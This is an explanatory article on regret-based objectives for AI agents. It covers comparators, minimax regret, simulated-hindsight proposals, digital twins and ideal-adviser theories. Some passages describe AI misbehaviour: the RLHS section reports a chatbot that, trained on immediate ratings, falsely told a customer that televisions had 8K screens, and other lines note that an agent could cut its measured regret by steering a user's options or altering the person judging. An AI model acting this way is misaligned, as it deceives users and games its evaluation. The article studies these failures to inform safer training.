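# Failure modes of regret-based objectives for AI agents

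## What does it mean to give an AI agent a regret-based objective?

In decision theory and machine learning, regret is the amount by which an agent's result falls short of what some standard of comparison would have achieved in its place. An AI agent has a regret-based objective when its developers train it to keep regret small, or when they count it as safe because its regret is small. Such objectives appeal for AI safety partly because a person can often recognise that a decision turned out worse than it might have, even if she could never write down everything she cares about.

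The definition needs a little vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action and stands for what somebody wants. The expected value of a policy π, written $V(\pi)$, is the total reward that the policy collects on average, with each possible course of events weighted by its probability. The comparator is the action, policy or idealised agent that serves as the yardstick, and $V^*$ is its expected value. Then

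$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = V^* - V(\pi).$$

The subtraction is trivial. Almost everything contentious about regret sits in the choice of $V^*$.

### Comparators and totals

Suppose an AI assistant advises a commuter each morning whether to cycle or take the bus. Cycling is worth 10 points to her on a dry day and 2 on a wet one, and the bus is worth 6 in any weather. Over ten working days, six dry and four wet, the assistant's advice earns her 64 points.

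The most lenient of the usual comparators is the best fixed action, the single choice that would have earned the most if she had repeated it every day. Here that is cycling, which would have earned 68, so the assistant's regret is 4. The best policy, which is to cycle on dry days and take the bus on wet ones, would have earned 84, for a regret of 20. A human expert falls between the two. A neighbour who reads the sky correctly on eight mornings out of ten would have earned 76, for a regret of 12. Regret can also be negative, though not against the best policy available. Against a newcomer who takes the bus every day and earns 60, the assistant's regret is −4.

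So the same advice can look close to ideal or rather poor, depending on what it is compared with. Adding comparators to the set never lowers $V^*$, because the best of the original comparators is still available. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on how to state precisely what a capable AI system can do, calls such a set a "comparison class". One of its examples is the class of all strategies that any living human could carry out. A system with no regret against that class is superhuman at the task.

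An idealised version of the person, the commuter as she would choose if she knew more or thought more clearly, is a stranger comparator than any of these because she might change the scores themselves. The neighbour and the best policy both get their scores from a reward function that somebody has already written down. But if the commuter learned how often cyclists get hurt on her route, she might stop giving 10 points to a dry day on the bike. The idealised commuter would then determine how choices are scored as well as which choice the agent's is compared with, and nobody can observe her directly.

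There are also several ways to summarize regret. Cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds, which is 20 for the assistant against the best policy. Average regret divides that sum by the number of rounds, which gives 2 a day. Expected regret averages over chance, and sometimes also over the environments the agent might face, weighted by their probabilities. Worst-case regret is the largest regret in any environment under consideration, and it uses no probabilities for the environments.

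Regret in this mathematical sense differs from the emotion, a person's wish that she had chosen otherwise, and either can occur without the other. Suppose the commuter cycles on a morning with a 95% chance of staying dry and gets soaked. She may well wish she had taken the bus, but the best policy available to her that morning would also have had her cycle, so she has no regret against that policy. A commuter who never hears of a new express train feels nothing, but her regret against a policy that uses the train grows daily. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to establish the concept, called the quantity "loss" in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) because "regret" seemed to him "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out about the loss.

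### When minimising regret is just maximising reward

If $V^*$ is the same number whatever the agent does, the policy with the smallest regret is the policy with the largest expected value:

$$\arg\min_\pi \,[V^* - V(\pi)] = \arg\max_\pi V(\pi).$$

Each extra point for the commuter takes one point off the assistant's regret, because the best possible score stays fixed at 84. Minimizing regret therefore leads to the same choice of policy as maximizing the score. This also holds under uncertainty if the agent has probabilities to work with, because expected regret is the average of $V^*$ minus the average of $V(\pi)$, and the policy doesn't affect the average of $V^*$. In this setting, regret adds a meaningful zero, which makes the result easier to interpret. An observer learns little from a score of 64 alone, but quite a lot from knowing that it is 20 points below the best possible. If the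 reward function omits road accidents, however, the regret calculated from it omits them too.

The equivalence breaks when the agent can affect the comparator. If the assistant talks the commuter into selling her bicycle, the best she can now do is 60 points, by bus, and the assistant gets her all 60. Its regret, calculated in the world without the bicycle, has fallen from 20 to 0, but she is four points worse off. Arbital describes a related ambiguity for an agent whose user scores its possible actions after it has acted, since the action may have changed the world or the user's judgement before the scores arrive. One possible guarantee is that the agent chose well under the scores as given (low external regret, in the standard terminology). A more demanding guarantee also takes into account what the scores would have been had the agent acted differently, as policy regret does over a whole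 course of play. Different algorithms achieve the two guarantees, and the essay rates the first, which is easier to achieve, as more useful for controlling AI systems.

The equivalence between minimizing regret and maximizing expected reward also fails when several reward functions are possible and nobody has probabilities for them. Each reward function has its own best policy and its own $V^*$, so there is no single constant to subtract. The equivalence also fails when a person judges the agent, because $V^*$ is then her estimate of what could have happened, which may differ from case to case and may be wrong.

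### A bold option and a safe one

A small table shows what happens when there is more than one $V^*$. An agent must choose between a bold option and a safe one without any idea which of two states, A or B, the world is in. The bold option gives a reward of 12 in state A and 0 in state B, while the safe option gives 5 in both.

| Option | State A | State B | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
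| Bold | pays 12, regret 0 | pays 0, regret 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe | pays 5, regret 7 | pays 5, regret 0 | 5 | 7 |

Each regret is the best payoff in the column (12 in state A, 5 in state B) minus the option's own payoff. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that is the bold option, whose largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for the safe option. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst-case payoff, chooses the safe option because its guaranteed 5 beats the bold option's possible 0. Both rules are cautious, but maximin protects against a bad outcome and minimax regret against a large missed opportunity.

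If state A has probability $p$, the bold option has the higher expected payoff when $12p > 5$, that is, when $p$ is above 5/12. It has the lower expected regret when $5(1-p) < 7p$, which gives the same threshold, so minimising expected regret and maximising expected reward favour the same option at every value of $p$. Minimax regret does not depend on $p$, so it still selects the bold option at $p = 0.3, where that option pays 3.6 on average and the alternative pays a certain 5. The departure from ordinary reward maximisation therefore comes from the worst-case step, not from the subtraction that defines regret.

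The two states could also be two hypotheses about what a person wants. AI safety researchers use minimax regret to handle this kind of uncertainty, but they disagree about whether it protects the person from a mistaken reward function.

Savage also let the chooser randomise. If the agent takes the bold option with probability 7/12, its expected regret is 35/12, or about 2.9, in either state. This is below the maximum regret of 5 from always choosing the bold option.

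Savage objected that the worst-payoff rule can make evidence useless, and he illustrated this with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder loses 1 unit of utility. Climbing the old one loses 10 units if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Suppose the owner has a free test that passes every sound ladder and one defective ladder in a hundred. If she trusts the test, her expected payoff with a defective ladder is −1.09, which is worse than the −1 she gets by always buying a new one. Under the worst-payoff rule, she therefore discards the old ladder whatever the test shows. Under minimax regret, she uses the test, because her largest regret from trusting it is 0.09, while her largest regret from always buying new is 2, which occurs when the old ladder is sound.

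### Where the idea came from

The idea of regret in decision theory is usually traced to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Parker, Grandi and Lorini, in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024), credit Savage and Niehans with introducing it independently. Savage claimed little originality and thought that Abraham Wald, who founded the minimax theory of statistics, had "more than foreshadowed" the idea. By 1971, Savage had come to list minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his day.

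Researchers also adopted regret in online learning, the study of agents that repeatedly make a decision and see some feedback. In 1952 Herbert Robbins applied it to the bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. Later researchers dropped the assumption that each machine has a steady rate of payment. No learner can hope to match the best sequence of choices when payoffs may follow any pattern, so these researchers asked only that it do nearly as well as the best single machine. This is why the best fixed action, a lenient comparator, became so common.

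### Three uses of regret

AI researchers use regret as a quantity to reduce in training, as a standard in proofs, and as evidence of what people value.

The most literal use of regret as an objective is in training. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) turns regret into a loss, the number that training reduces. One version uses swap regret, which compares the agent with a copy of itself that makes systematic substitutions, such as "cycle every time you would have said bus". Swap regret is attractive because training on it could lead several agents to an equilibrium, where none of them gains by such a substitution. The model has only one layer, so it is much simpler than a deployed assistant. The paper also cites earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that further training on regret signals helped language models adapt in single-agent settings.

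A regret bound is a proof that an agent's total regret stays below a stated amount. Usually the goal is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) applies this standard to language models that make decisions for people, with traders and inventory planners among the examples. The model should do at least as well as if it had always played the best fixed action in hindsight, whatever an adversary does. The paper treats it as an open question when training a model to predict the next word in game transcripts will produce an agent that meets this standard.

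The best achievable bound on regret depends on what the agent can observe. Arbital contrasts prediction with action. Once the next data point arrives, a forecaster can check how every rival in the comparison class would have done, so its regret need only grow with the logarithm of the size of the class. An agent that learns the payoff only of the action it took may have to try each strategy in turn, and its regret grows in proportion to the size of the class. For a class of 1,000 strategies, ignoring constants, that means a regret of roughly 7 for the forecaster and 1,000 for the agent.

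*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes an algorithm for post-training a language model on data from several sources, where each step reveals the model's losses on only a small batch. With $K$ sources and $T$ steps, the algorithm's regret grows no faster than about $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, logarithmic factors aside. The average regret per step is therefore at most about $(K/T)^{1/4}$, and halving that bound takes sixteen times as many steps. The theorem takes the losses as given and does not address whether they measure anything worth having.

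Regret also has a proven link to blame. Parker and colleagues hold an agent passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted the same. Their example is a robot that must water plants and empty bins in a shopping centre where a customer may get in its way. They compare ranked sets of satisfied and violated values, without numerical rewards, and also consider a second kind of responsibility that allows for excuses. They prove that the strategies that minimise both kinds of responsibility, judged in advance, are exactly the non-dominated strategies that minimise regret. A strategy is non-dominated if no alternative is always at least as good and sometimes better.

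The third use runs in the opposite direction, from a person's judgements to her values. Developers commonly train language models on human choices between pairs of responses and treat each choice as a sign of which response carries more reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, propose to read it as a sign of which response has less regret. People who judge half-finished reasoning, they argue, imagine how it will probably continue and compare it with what the writer could have done instead. In their model the regret of a reasoning step is the value of the best continuation from that point, minus the value of taking the step and then carrying on as the system that wrote it would. The probability that a person prefers one step to another is $\sigma(\mathrm{Reg}_2 - \mathrm{Reg}_1)$, where $\mathrm{Reg}_1$ is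 the regret of the preferred step and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. (They add up these shortfalls within one response, whereas online reinforcement learning adds them up over many attempts.)

A hypothetical example shows where the two readings disagree. One step leads to a value of 8 from a position where 10 was possible, and another leads to 4 from a position where 4 was the maximum. The first step wins if judged by value, but the second wins with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 88%, if judged by regret, because it achieved the maximum for its position while the first fell short by 2. If both steps had started from the same position, $V^*$ would have cancelled and the two readings would have agreed.

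Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. This is decent evidence that their method trains better models on those tasks, but weaker evidence about the people who supplied the judgements, because a training signal can help without accurately reflecting what those people had in mind. They base the psychology mainly on older research into how people imagine alternatives to what happened.

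## Can regret be measured by simulating what a person would choose in hindsight?

People are often better judges of a decision once they have seen how it turned out. An AI agent advising a woman on whether to move to a new town can't wait ten years for her verdict, but it might simulate those years, tell a simulated copy of her how they went, and see whether the copy would still choose to move. If that worked, the agent could measure regret without anyone writing a reward function.

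The fullest version of this idea is an informal, partly joking proposal from 2014. Its author doubted that people have utility functions, meaning consistent numerical scores for outcomes, which their choices maximise. People sometimes accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money, which nobody with consistent scores would do. The author therefore tried to identify good advice without assuming a utility function.

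### The game tree

The proposal models a person only as a probability distribution over actions, given her beliefs and the state of the world. It isn't meant to explain why she would choose one action over another.

She then plays a game against Nature, which stands for everything outside her control. They take turns, starting with her, up to a planning horizon $H$, say ten years. The possible games form a tree. Each branch has a probability that depends on what has happened so far, and the probabilities of the branches leaving any point add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end.

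The next step is to mark the end points that the person would regret. The simulation takes what she knows at an end point and transfers it into the mind of her earlier self. If the earlier self's most likely action changes, the end point counts as regretted. It also counts as regretted if the self who lived through it all would most likely choose differently on being sent back. The probability of regret is the total probability of the marked end points:

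$$P_H(\text{regret}) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell)\, m(\ell),$$

where $P(\ell)$ is the probability of reaching end point $\ell$ by time $H$, and $m(\ell)$ is 1 if that end point counts as regretted and 0 if it doesn't. The agent treats this sum as a loss and gives the advice that makes it smallest.

Suppose moving to the new town ends badly with probability 0.4, and the woman regrets the move only in that case. Staying is dull, and she regrets it with probability 0.5. She is less likely to regret moving, so the agent advises her to move.

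What she does at her own turns is ambiguous. The stated assumption is that a real person would take her most likely action, but the sum includes paths on which she does something less likely. Suppose that once she has moved, she accepts a certain job with probability 0.6 and declines it with probability 0.4. She would regret accepting it 10% of the time and declining it 80% of the time. If she always takes her most likely action, her probability of regret from this decision is 0.10. If she acts at random according to her probabilities, it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38.

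The most likely action also depends on how finely the modeller divides the options. If a person would stay with probability 0.4, move to the coast with probability 0.35 and move to the mountains with probability 0.25, her most likely action is to stay. If the modeller merges the two moves into one option, her most likely action is to move, with probability 0.6. Whether a piece of news changes her most likely action can therefore depend on how the modeller groups the options, even though the grouping changes nothing about her.

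### Two tests joined by "or"

The marking rule contains two tests. Under the informed-choice test, an outcome counts as regretted if the person would have chosen differently had they known about it beforehand. Under the later-self test, it counts as regretted if the person, having lived through it, would choose differently if sent back. The two tests can disagree completely, but the proposal joins them with "or" as if they were roughly equivalent.

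Suppose a young man is deciding whether to enter a monastery. He is told that in twenty years he will have lost touch with his friends and will spend his days contentedly in prayer. This appalls him, so he stays out. But if he had become a monk, he would look back after those twenty years and choose to enter again. He becomes an accountant instead, a future he found perfectly acceptable when he heard about it, but in middle age he wishes he had become a monk.

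| Choice | Informed-choice test | Later-self test | Either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the monastery | regretted | not regretted | regretted |
| Stay out | not regretted | regretted | regretted |

Used separately, the two tests yield clear but opposite advice for him. If either test is enough to establish regret, both choices have a regret probability of 1, and the agent has nothing to recommend. Requiring both tests to agree doesn't help, because then neither choice counts as regretted. A developer has to decide whose view matters. This is a familiar difficulty for ideal-adviser theories in ethics, which define a person's good by what a better-informed version of her would want.

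One advantage of consulting the later self is that she knows what the life was like as well as the facts about it. One reader of the proposal thought that consulting her could also help people resist hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give far too much weight to immediate rewards. For example, someone who thinks about how they will feel next month may find it easier not to use their credit card.

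The later self may misjudge the life it looks back on. Elmore (2017), in *The remembering self needs to get real about the experiencing self*, argues that behavioural economists too readily trust the self who looks back, especially near death. In her view, its account of a life is often "aspirational and warped". A person who wishes she had spent less time on Facebook might have been happier if she had, or she may just want to think of herself as someone who didn't spend her evenings there. The later-self test would mark the outcome as regretted in both cases, since she would choose differently either way.

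### A dull evening counts as much as ruin

The bad ending for the woman who might move could be much worse. Instead of a disappointing job and a damp flat, she could lose her savings, her health and contact with her family. If the probability of this ending is still 0.4, neither the probability that she regrets moving nor the advice changes, because she would regret either bad ending.

The method counts regrets and ignores their size. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which concerns systems that suggest activities and trips, uses the usual definition, under which regret has a size. There, a recommendation passes if its expected regret is below a chosen tolerance. (The paper adds a separate check for recommendations that leave the user worse off in absolute terms, because regret can be low when every option is bad.)

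The advice can change when the size of each regret is counted. If a regretted stay falls short by 10 points, staying has an expected regret of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Moving has an expected regret of 0.4 times the shortfall in the bad ending, so it becomes the worse choice once that shortfall exceeds 12.5 points. If the bad ending is a ruin that falls 100 points short, moving has an expected regret of 40.

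The problem also arises in ordinary decisions. Suppose a homeowner has a house worth 300,000 dollars, with a 1% chance that a fire will destroy it this year. Full insurance costs 2,000 dollars, which is less than her expected loss of 3,000 dollars without it. She has a 99% chance of regretting the insurance, because she would not have bought it had she known there would be no fire, but only a 1% chance of regretting going without it. An agent that minimises the probability of regret would therefore advise her against insurance at any price above zero. When regret is weighted by size, her expected regret is 1,980 dollars with insurance and 2,980 dollars without it, so she should buy it.

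The marking rule is based on what the earlier self would do if she knew the outcome, so bad luck and bad judgement both count as regret. A defender might reply that a sensible person doesn't regret insuring a house that didn't burn down. One reader of the proposal similarly argued that an investor whose model of the risks was correct should be prepared not to regret a loss. That seems right, but the simulation can't separate bad luck from bad judgement without a standard for what counts as a reasonable decision given what the person knew at the time. The proposal was meant to avoid needing such a standard.

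The simulated person's choice probabilities do contain some information about size, which the marking rule discards. Suppose that she would move with probability 0.4 if told to expect mild disappointment, and with probability 0.01 if told to expect ruin. The rule treats both as a changed mind. If her choices follow the curve $\sigma$ that Kim and colleagues used to model preferences between reasoning steps, one can work backwards from the probabilities to the values:

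$$\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.4, \qquad \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -4.6.$$

Moving is then 0.4 points worse than staying in the first case and 4.6 points worse in the second. This would repair the example, but it would require assuming that the woman has a utility function and that her behaviour reveals it in one particular way.

### Does it avoid assuming what people value?

The author's main claim for the method was that it avoids circularity. An ideal adviser is supposed to tell us what is good for a person, but building one means giving it perfect skill at pursuing her goals, which already requires a theory of what her goals are. A reader pointed out that statisticians have formal methods for minimising regret. Those methods measure regret in utility, and the author replied that the simulation method was meant to do without a theory of value.

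The claim holds in a narrow sense, because nobody has to supply a utility function for the tree and the person's choices needn't satisfy the usual axioms of consistency. For this reason, another reader liked the proposal better than its author did, and doubted that violating those axioms is irrational.

Minimising the probability of regret is the same as maximising the expected value of a score that is −1 at every regretted end point and 0 at every other. That score is a crude utility function over the person's possible histories. It treats ruin as exactly as bad as a dull decade she regrets, and a wonderful life as no better than one she merely wouldn't change. Because the method doesn't measure how much she cares about each regret, it implicitly assumes she cares about all of them equally.

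Reading a changed choice as evidence of a mistake also involves a value judgement. *Normative assumptions*, an online essay on inferring values from behaviour, represents a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, the procedure that turns her rewards into actions. An observer sees only the actions, $p(R)$. The essay argues that behaviour alone can't establish either $p$ or $R$, because a planner that maximises $R$ behaves just like one that minimises $-R$. The woman who moves may want to move and plan well, or she may want to stay and choose the actions that least satisfy that preference.

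*Normative assumptions* examines whether regret can show that a person is rational, using a case in which he can raise or lower his chance of being given a sword. If he says afterwards that he wanted the sword, he looks rational if he tried to get it and anti-rational if he tried to avoid it. But he might be rational when he acts and anti-rational when he talks, or the reverse. These mixed explanations are more complicated, so a preference for simple explanations counts against them, particularly when the experiment is repeated in many variants. The conclusion that he is probably rational still depends on assuming that he is always correct when he expresses regret.

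Using a game tree to simulate what a person would choose in hindsight measures regret only if we assume that she would use what she learned to choose better. This is reasonable in many cases, and people often assume it about each other. But someone who plans backwards, choosing the option she expects to go worse, might switch to staying after learning that moving would go well. The informed-choice test would then count moving as a regretted choice even though it had a good outcome. The tree's probabilities describe only what she would do, so concluding that she should have chosen differently requires an assumption from outside the tree.

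### What the simulation has to get right

Even if we grant that step, the method needs a model of the person that stays accurate in situations she has never been in. Researchers now build rough versions of such models, called digital twins, by giving a language model someone's earlier answers and asking it to predict new ones. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset of more than two thousand people, with 500 questions per person as input and 88 held back for testing. That coverage of each person is unusually broad, but the paper cautions that breadth alone doesn't produce a faithful twin.

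*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. The paper also describes a way to grade twins that allows for human inconsistency. Researchers ask a participant the same questions again after two weeks, then divide the twin's accuracy by the share of her own answers that she repeats. If she repeats 80% of her answers and the twin predicts 68% of them, the twin scores 0.85. A perfect score of 1 would mean that the twin predicts her answers as well as she reproduces them after two weeks. It would be weak evidence of how well the twin predicts her after a divorce or ten years in another country, and the game tree depends most on those predictions.

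Errors also accumulate along the tree. If a twin gets each decision right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all twenty decisions in a sequence right only about 12% of the time.

The proposal would transfer the "relevant" beliefs from the later self to the earlier one, but someone has to decide which beliefs are relevant. The woman might keep her original choice if she is told only that she will be lonely, but change it if she is given the memory of forty Sundays spent alone. If the simulation transfers every memory and the changes of outlook that came with it, the informed earlier self is more or less the later self, and the two tests no longer differ.

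How a simulated future is told also matters. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 192 people aged 18 to 28, each torn between two options such as law school and medical school. Participants described their values and hopes in a questionnaire. Some then talked with an animated avatar that had their face, aged by thirty years, and a clone of their voice, and that spoke as if it had lived with one of the choices. A control group did guided imagination exercises instead.

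Participants who met only one self shifted towards the option that self had taken, whichever it was. Those who met both selves shifted in both directions. When the system added a third self, who had followed a path the participant hadn't mentioned, more people chose that path than in the control group.

The researchers call the avatars "simulations, not prophecies" and intended them to prompt reflection. The five groups averaged fewer than forty people each, and the study recorded what participants said they would choose, not how their lives went. The results still complicate the informed-choice test, because if a vivid account of either future makes that future more attractive, the change in someone's choice reflects the presentation as well as the outcome. They also suggest that whether a person "would have chosen differently" depends on which alternatives she is shown.

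### Regret probabilities of 1 and 0

If a person's probability of regret is 1 however far ahead the simulation looks, she would want to change an earlier choice in every possible life. The author boldly concluded that such a person's mind is thoroughly irrational, probably because of circular preferences or some other internal contradiction.

Both outcomes can count as regretted even if the woman's preferences aren't circular, because she is told only how her own path turned out. If she hears that moving left her lonely, she chooses to stay, which she imagines as cosy, and if she hears that staying was dull, she chooses to move, which she imagines as an adventure. She overrates whichever option she hasn't heard about. Telling her how both options would have gone could fix this, and the travel recommender's formula in effect does so by comparing each option with the best one available.

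Pruss (2025) discusses a harder puzzle, in which you choose between A and B, and learning that you chose either one seems to oblige you to regret it. One response is that both choices are irrational. Pruss is unsure, but leans towards the view that this kind of regret is compatible with a decision that was neither rational nor irrational. If he is right, even regret that a person can foresee with certainty doesn't prove that her mind is defective.

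At the other extreme, the author joked that anyone with a regret probability of 0 is either an unreflective idiot or God. Neither would change a choice after learning more, the idiot because he never changes his mind and God because he already knows everything. Everyone in between is "semi-rational" and can use the method. A reader objected that regret would be useless to an optimal superintelligence, which would know it had made the best choice its information allowed. The author agreed that the measure was useless to such an agent and said it was meant for agents that fall short of optimal. But even a perfect reasoner would sometimes have chosen differently had it known the outcome, like the commuter who chose well and still got soaked, and the informed-choice test counts that as regret.

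People who say they feel no regret don't fit either description. In *Deconfusing regret*, an online discussion of the emotion, one participant sees no point in getting upset about things beyond his control and tries to learn from them and do better next time. His felt regret may be close to zero, but the later-self test can still mark his outcomes as regretted, because someone who would do better next time would choose differently if sent back. An agent could also bring regret to zero by altering or removing the person who judges the outcomes.

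The author expected the advice to improve as $H$ grows, because a longer simulation gives the person more experience to reflect on, but admitted having no proof that the probability of regret converges. Convergence depends on whether an outcome still counts as regretted after the person stops regretting it, which the proposal doesn't specify. If it does, the probability can't fall as $H$ grows, and since it can't exceed 1, it must converge. But the limit may be 1 for almost everyone. A person with an independent 5% chance each year of making a decision that she would later change has a 95% chance of making at least one in sixty years.

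If the simulation instead re-evaluates each life from its latest point, the person can stop regretting old mistakes, so the probability of regret can fall again and may never converge. For example, if a person who emigrated regrets it every winter and is glad of it every summer, the probability will alternate between 1 and 0 for as long as the simulation runs.

### Training a chatbot on simulated hindsight

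The closest thing to a working version is much more modest. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators rate a conversation as soon as it ends. At that point they can only guess whether the advice was good, and the chatbot has just influenced their guess. A customer who is told that a television has every feature she wants will give a high rating, even if it doesn't.

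Write $\mathrm{EU}(s)$ for the user's expected utility if the world is really in state $s$. The two kinds of feedback then approximate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[\mathrm{EU}(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[\mathrm{EU}(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation and $P^W$ is what a separate simulation, the world model, implies about the state of the world. The chatbot can raise the first quantity by making $b$ more optimistic. It can't raise the second that way if the simulation never sees the sales talk. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the user's decision and its outcome, and show the outcome to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by distorting what it tells the user, because the errors don't depend on what it says.

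In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, and the user had to ask about them. Training on immediate ratings raised the user's satisfaction but lowered their actual utility until it was negative. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when none did. After training on simulated hindsight, the chatbot said that none of them qualified, and satisfaction and utility both rose. A study with human users also found improvements in both.

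This is good evidence that ratings given too early can mislead and that looking further ahead helps. For training, a larger language model played both the evaluator and the world model, so the chatbots learned from simulated people, much as the game tree would require. But whether a television has an 8K screen is a simple fact that the buyer learns within an hour. In the formal model, the horizon is assumed to be long enough for the user to experience the outcomes, and such a horizon is easy to choose for a purchase but hard to choose for a career.

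The chatbots learned from comparisons between pairs of conversations, so training them didn't require a formula for what users value. Liang and colleagues needed one to test whether the training had worked. They scored a user 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed her requirement. If the product was suitable, her score was the lowest price at which she could have met the requirement, divided by the price she paid.

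## Which informed version of the person should set the standard?

Buying a television doesn't change what a person wants, but a career, a religious life or a child can, so her earlier and later selves may both be well informed and still disagree. Philosophers have long argued over whether some informed version of a person could settle what is good for her, and the versions they have proposed could also serve as the comparator in a regret-based objective.

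The best-known candidate comes from *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986). Railton imagines Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who wants a glass of milk. Milk is hard to digest and would make Lonnie feel worse, while water or clear soda would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want a clear drink, and on Railton's theory that is why it is good for him. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory. Railton labels the ordinary person A and the adviser A+. A+ knows everything about himself and his circumstances, can imagine it vividly, and makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants.

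*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Railton asking what A+, the informed version of a person A, would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The difference matters because becoming informed changes what a person needs. A woman about to move to Athens needs Greek lessons. A version of her who knew everything would already know Greek and have no use for lessons, but could still want them for her. A test based only on what the informed woman would choose for herself would count the lessons as a mistake.

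To turn this into a measure of regret, let $u_+(x)$ be how good A+ judges option $x$ to be for A. The comparator is the option that A+ most wants A to take, and the regret of option $a$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(a) = \max_b u_+(b) - u_+(a).$$

An assistant that brings Lonnie the milk he asked for has positive regret, even if Lonnie blames the heat for his stomach ache. But the formula requires numbers, and A+, the informed version of Lonnie, may only rank milk below soda without specifying how much worse it is. A+ may also know too much. If a homeowner's A+ knows the future, he would tell the homeowner not to insure a house that won't burn down.

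Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a related goal for a very powerful AI system, which would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", wherever people's wishes then agreed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains the version for one person with an example in which a friend asks for orange juice. There is none, so her host brings lemonade, guessing that she would have asked for it had she known what was in the refrigerator. Extrapolation can give a person more time to consider arguments, or more self-knowledge and self-control, as well as more facts. The comparator in this example is the drink the friend would have asked for after extrapolation.

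Arbital bases the extrapolation on the person's mind at one moment. If she took a pill that made her want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right. She would just have stopped wanting what is right. The comparator therefore stays the same when the person changes, whereas under the later-self test it changes with her.

### Can one adviser know many lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this whole approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of his paper, reconstructs the argument in logical steps. In outline, it goes like this:

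1. If a person's good is whatever she would prefer when fully informed, a single informed self must know what each of her possible lives would be like.
2. She can't learn this from descriptions, because she can discover some of what matters in a life only by living it.
3. If she lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the memories change how each new life feels, so she doesn't experience it as the actual person would.
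4. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the same lives differently at different times, and nothing settles which judgement counts.
5. So no informed self can give a single reliable ranking.

As an example of the third premise, someone who remembers living in six capital cities can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in one valley and never think of leaving.

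Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering character. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, illustrates the argument by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavour. Choosing peach over liquorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because it means cultivating or stifling certain sensibilities. An adviser can fully appreciate either life only if she is the right sort of person for it. To appreciate both, she would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

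Critics have attacked several of these steps. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa's doctoral thesis rejects the second premise, arguing that one can assess a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view. Stephen Campbell's master's thesis has the adviser compare lives two at a time, with a points system to break ties, and accepts that her ranking will be somewhat imprecise. The online discussion itself objects that Sobel needs the adviser never to err, a demand that would defeat every moral theory because someone can always construct a case in which its followers go wrong. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

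Demanding a perfect adviser makes especially little sense for an AI system. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* distinguishes a theory that defines what is good for a person from a method that helps an AI system find it out. Such a method can be useful even if it makes mistakes, whereas a definition has to be right in every case. Suppose the adviser's estimate of the value of any life can be wrong by up to 3 points. Regret is the difference between two such estimates, so it can be wrong by up to 6. A measured regret of 20 is then strong evidence that the person could have done better, while a measured regret of 4 could be entirely due to error. Similarly, one reader of *Against utilitarianism* argued that anyone can tell that Alice's life went better than Bob's if she spends her only day alive reading a good book and he spends his being beaten up by angry baboons.

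Sobel's argument is a stronger objection to the informed-choice test than to the later-self test, because the later self has lived one of the lives she is comparing. She still has to imagine the other life, which is a serious weakness in the test when she regrets not having lived it. For example, an accountant who wishes he had become a monk has no experience of monastic routines such as getting up at four in the morning to pray.

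### Why listen to the adviser?

Another of Rosati's arguments would apply even if a perfect adviser existed. She holds that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, but to understand the person's options, the adviser may need feelings that the person lacks. Norlin's example is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it, and then wants her to stop. Since she doesn't feel it herself, she may have no more reason to follow the advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of herself would pick.

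Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If the blunt friend would like to be kinder, the adviser's wish connects with something the friend cares about. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to someone who is content to be blunt.

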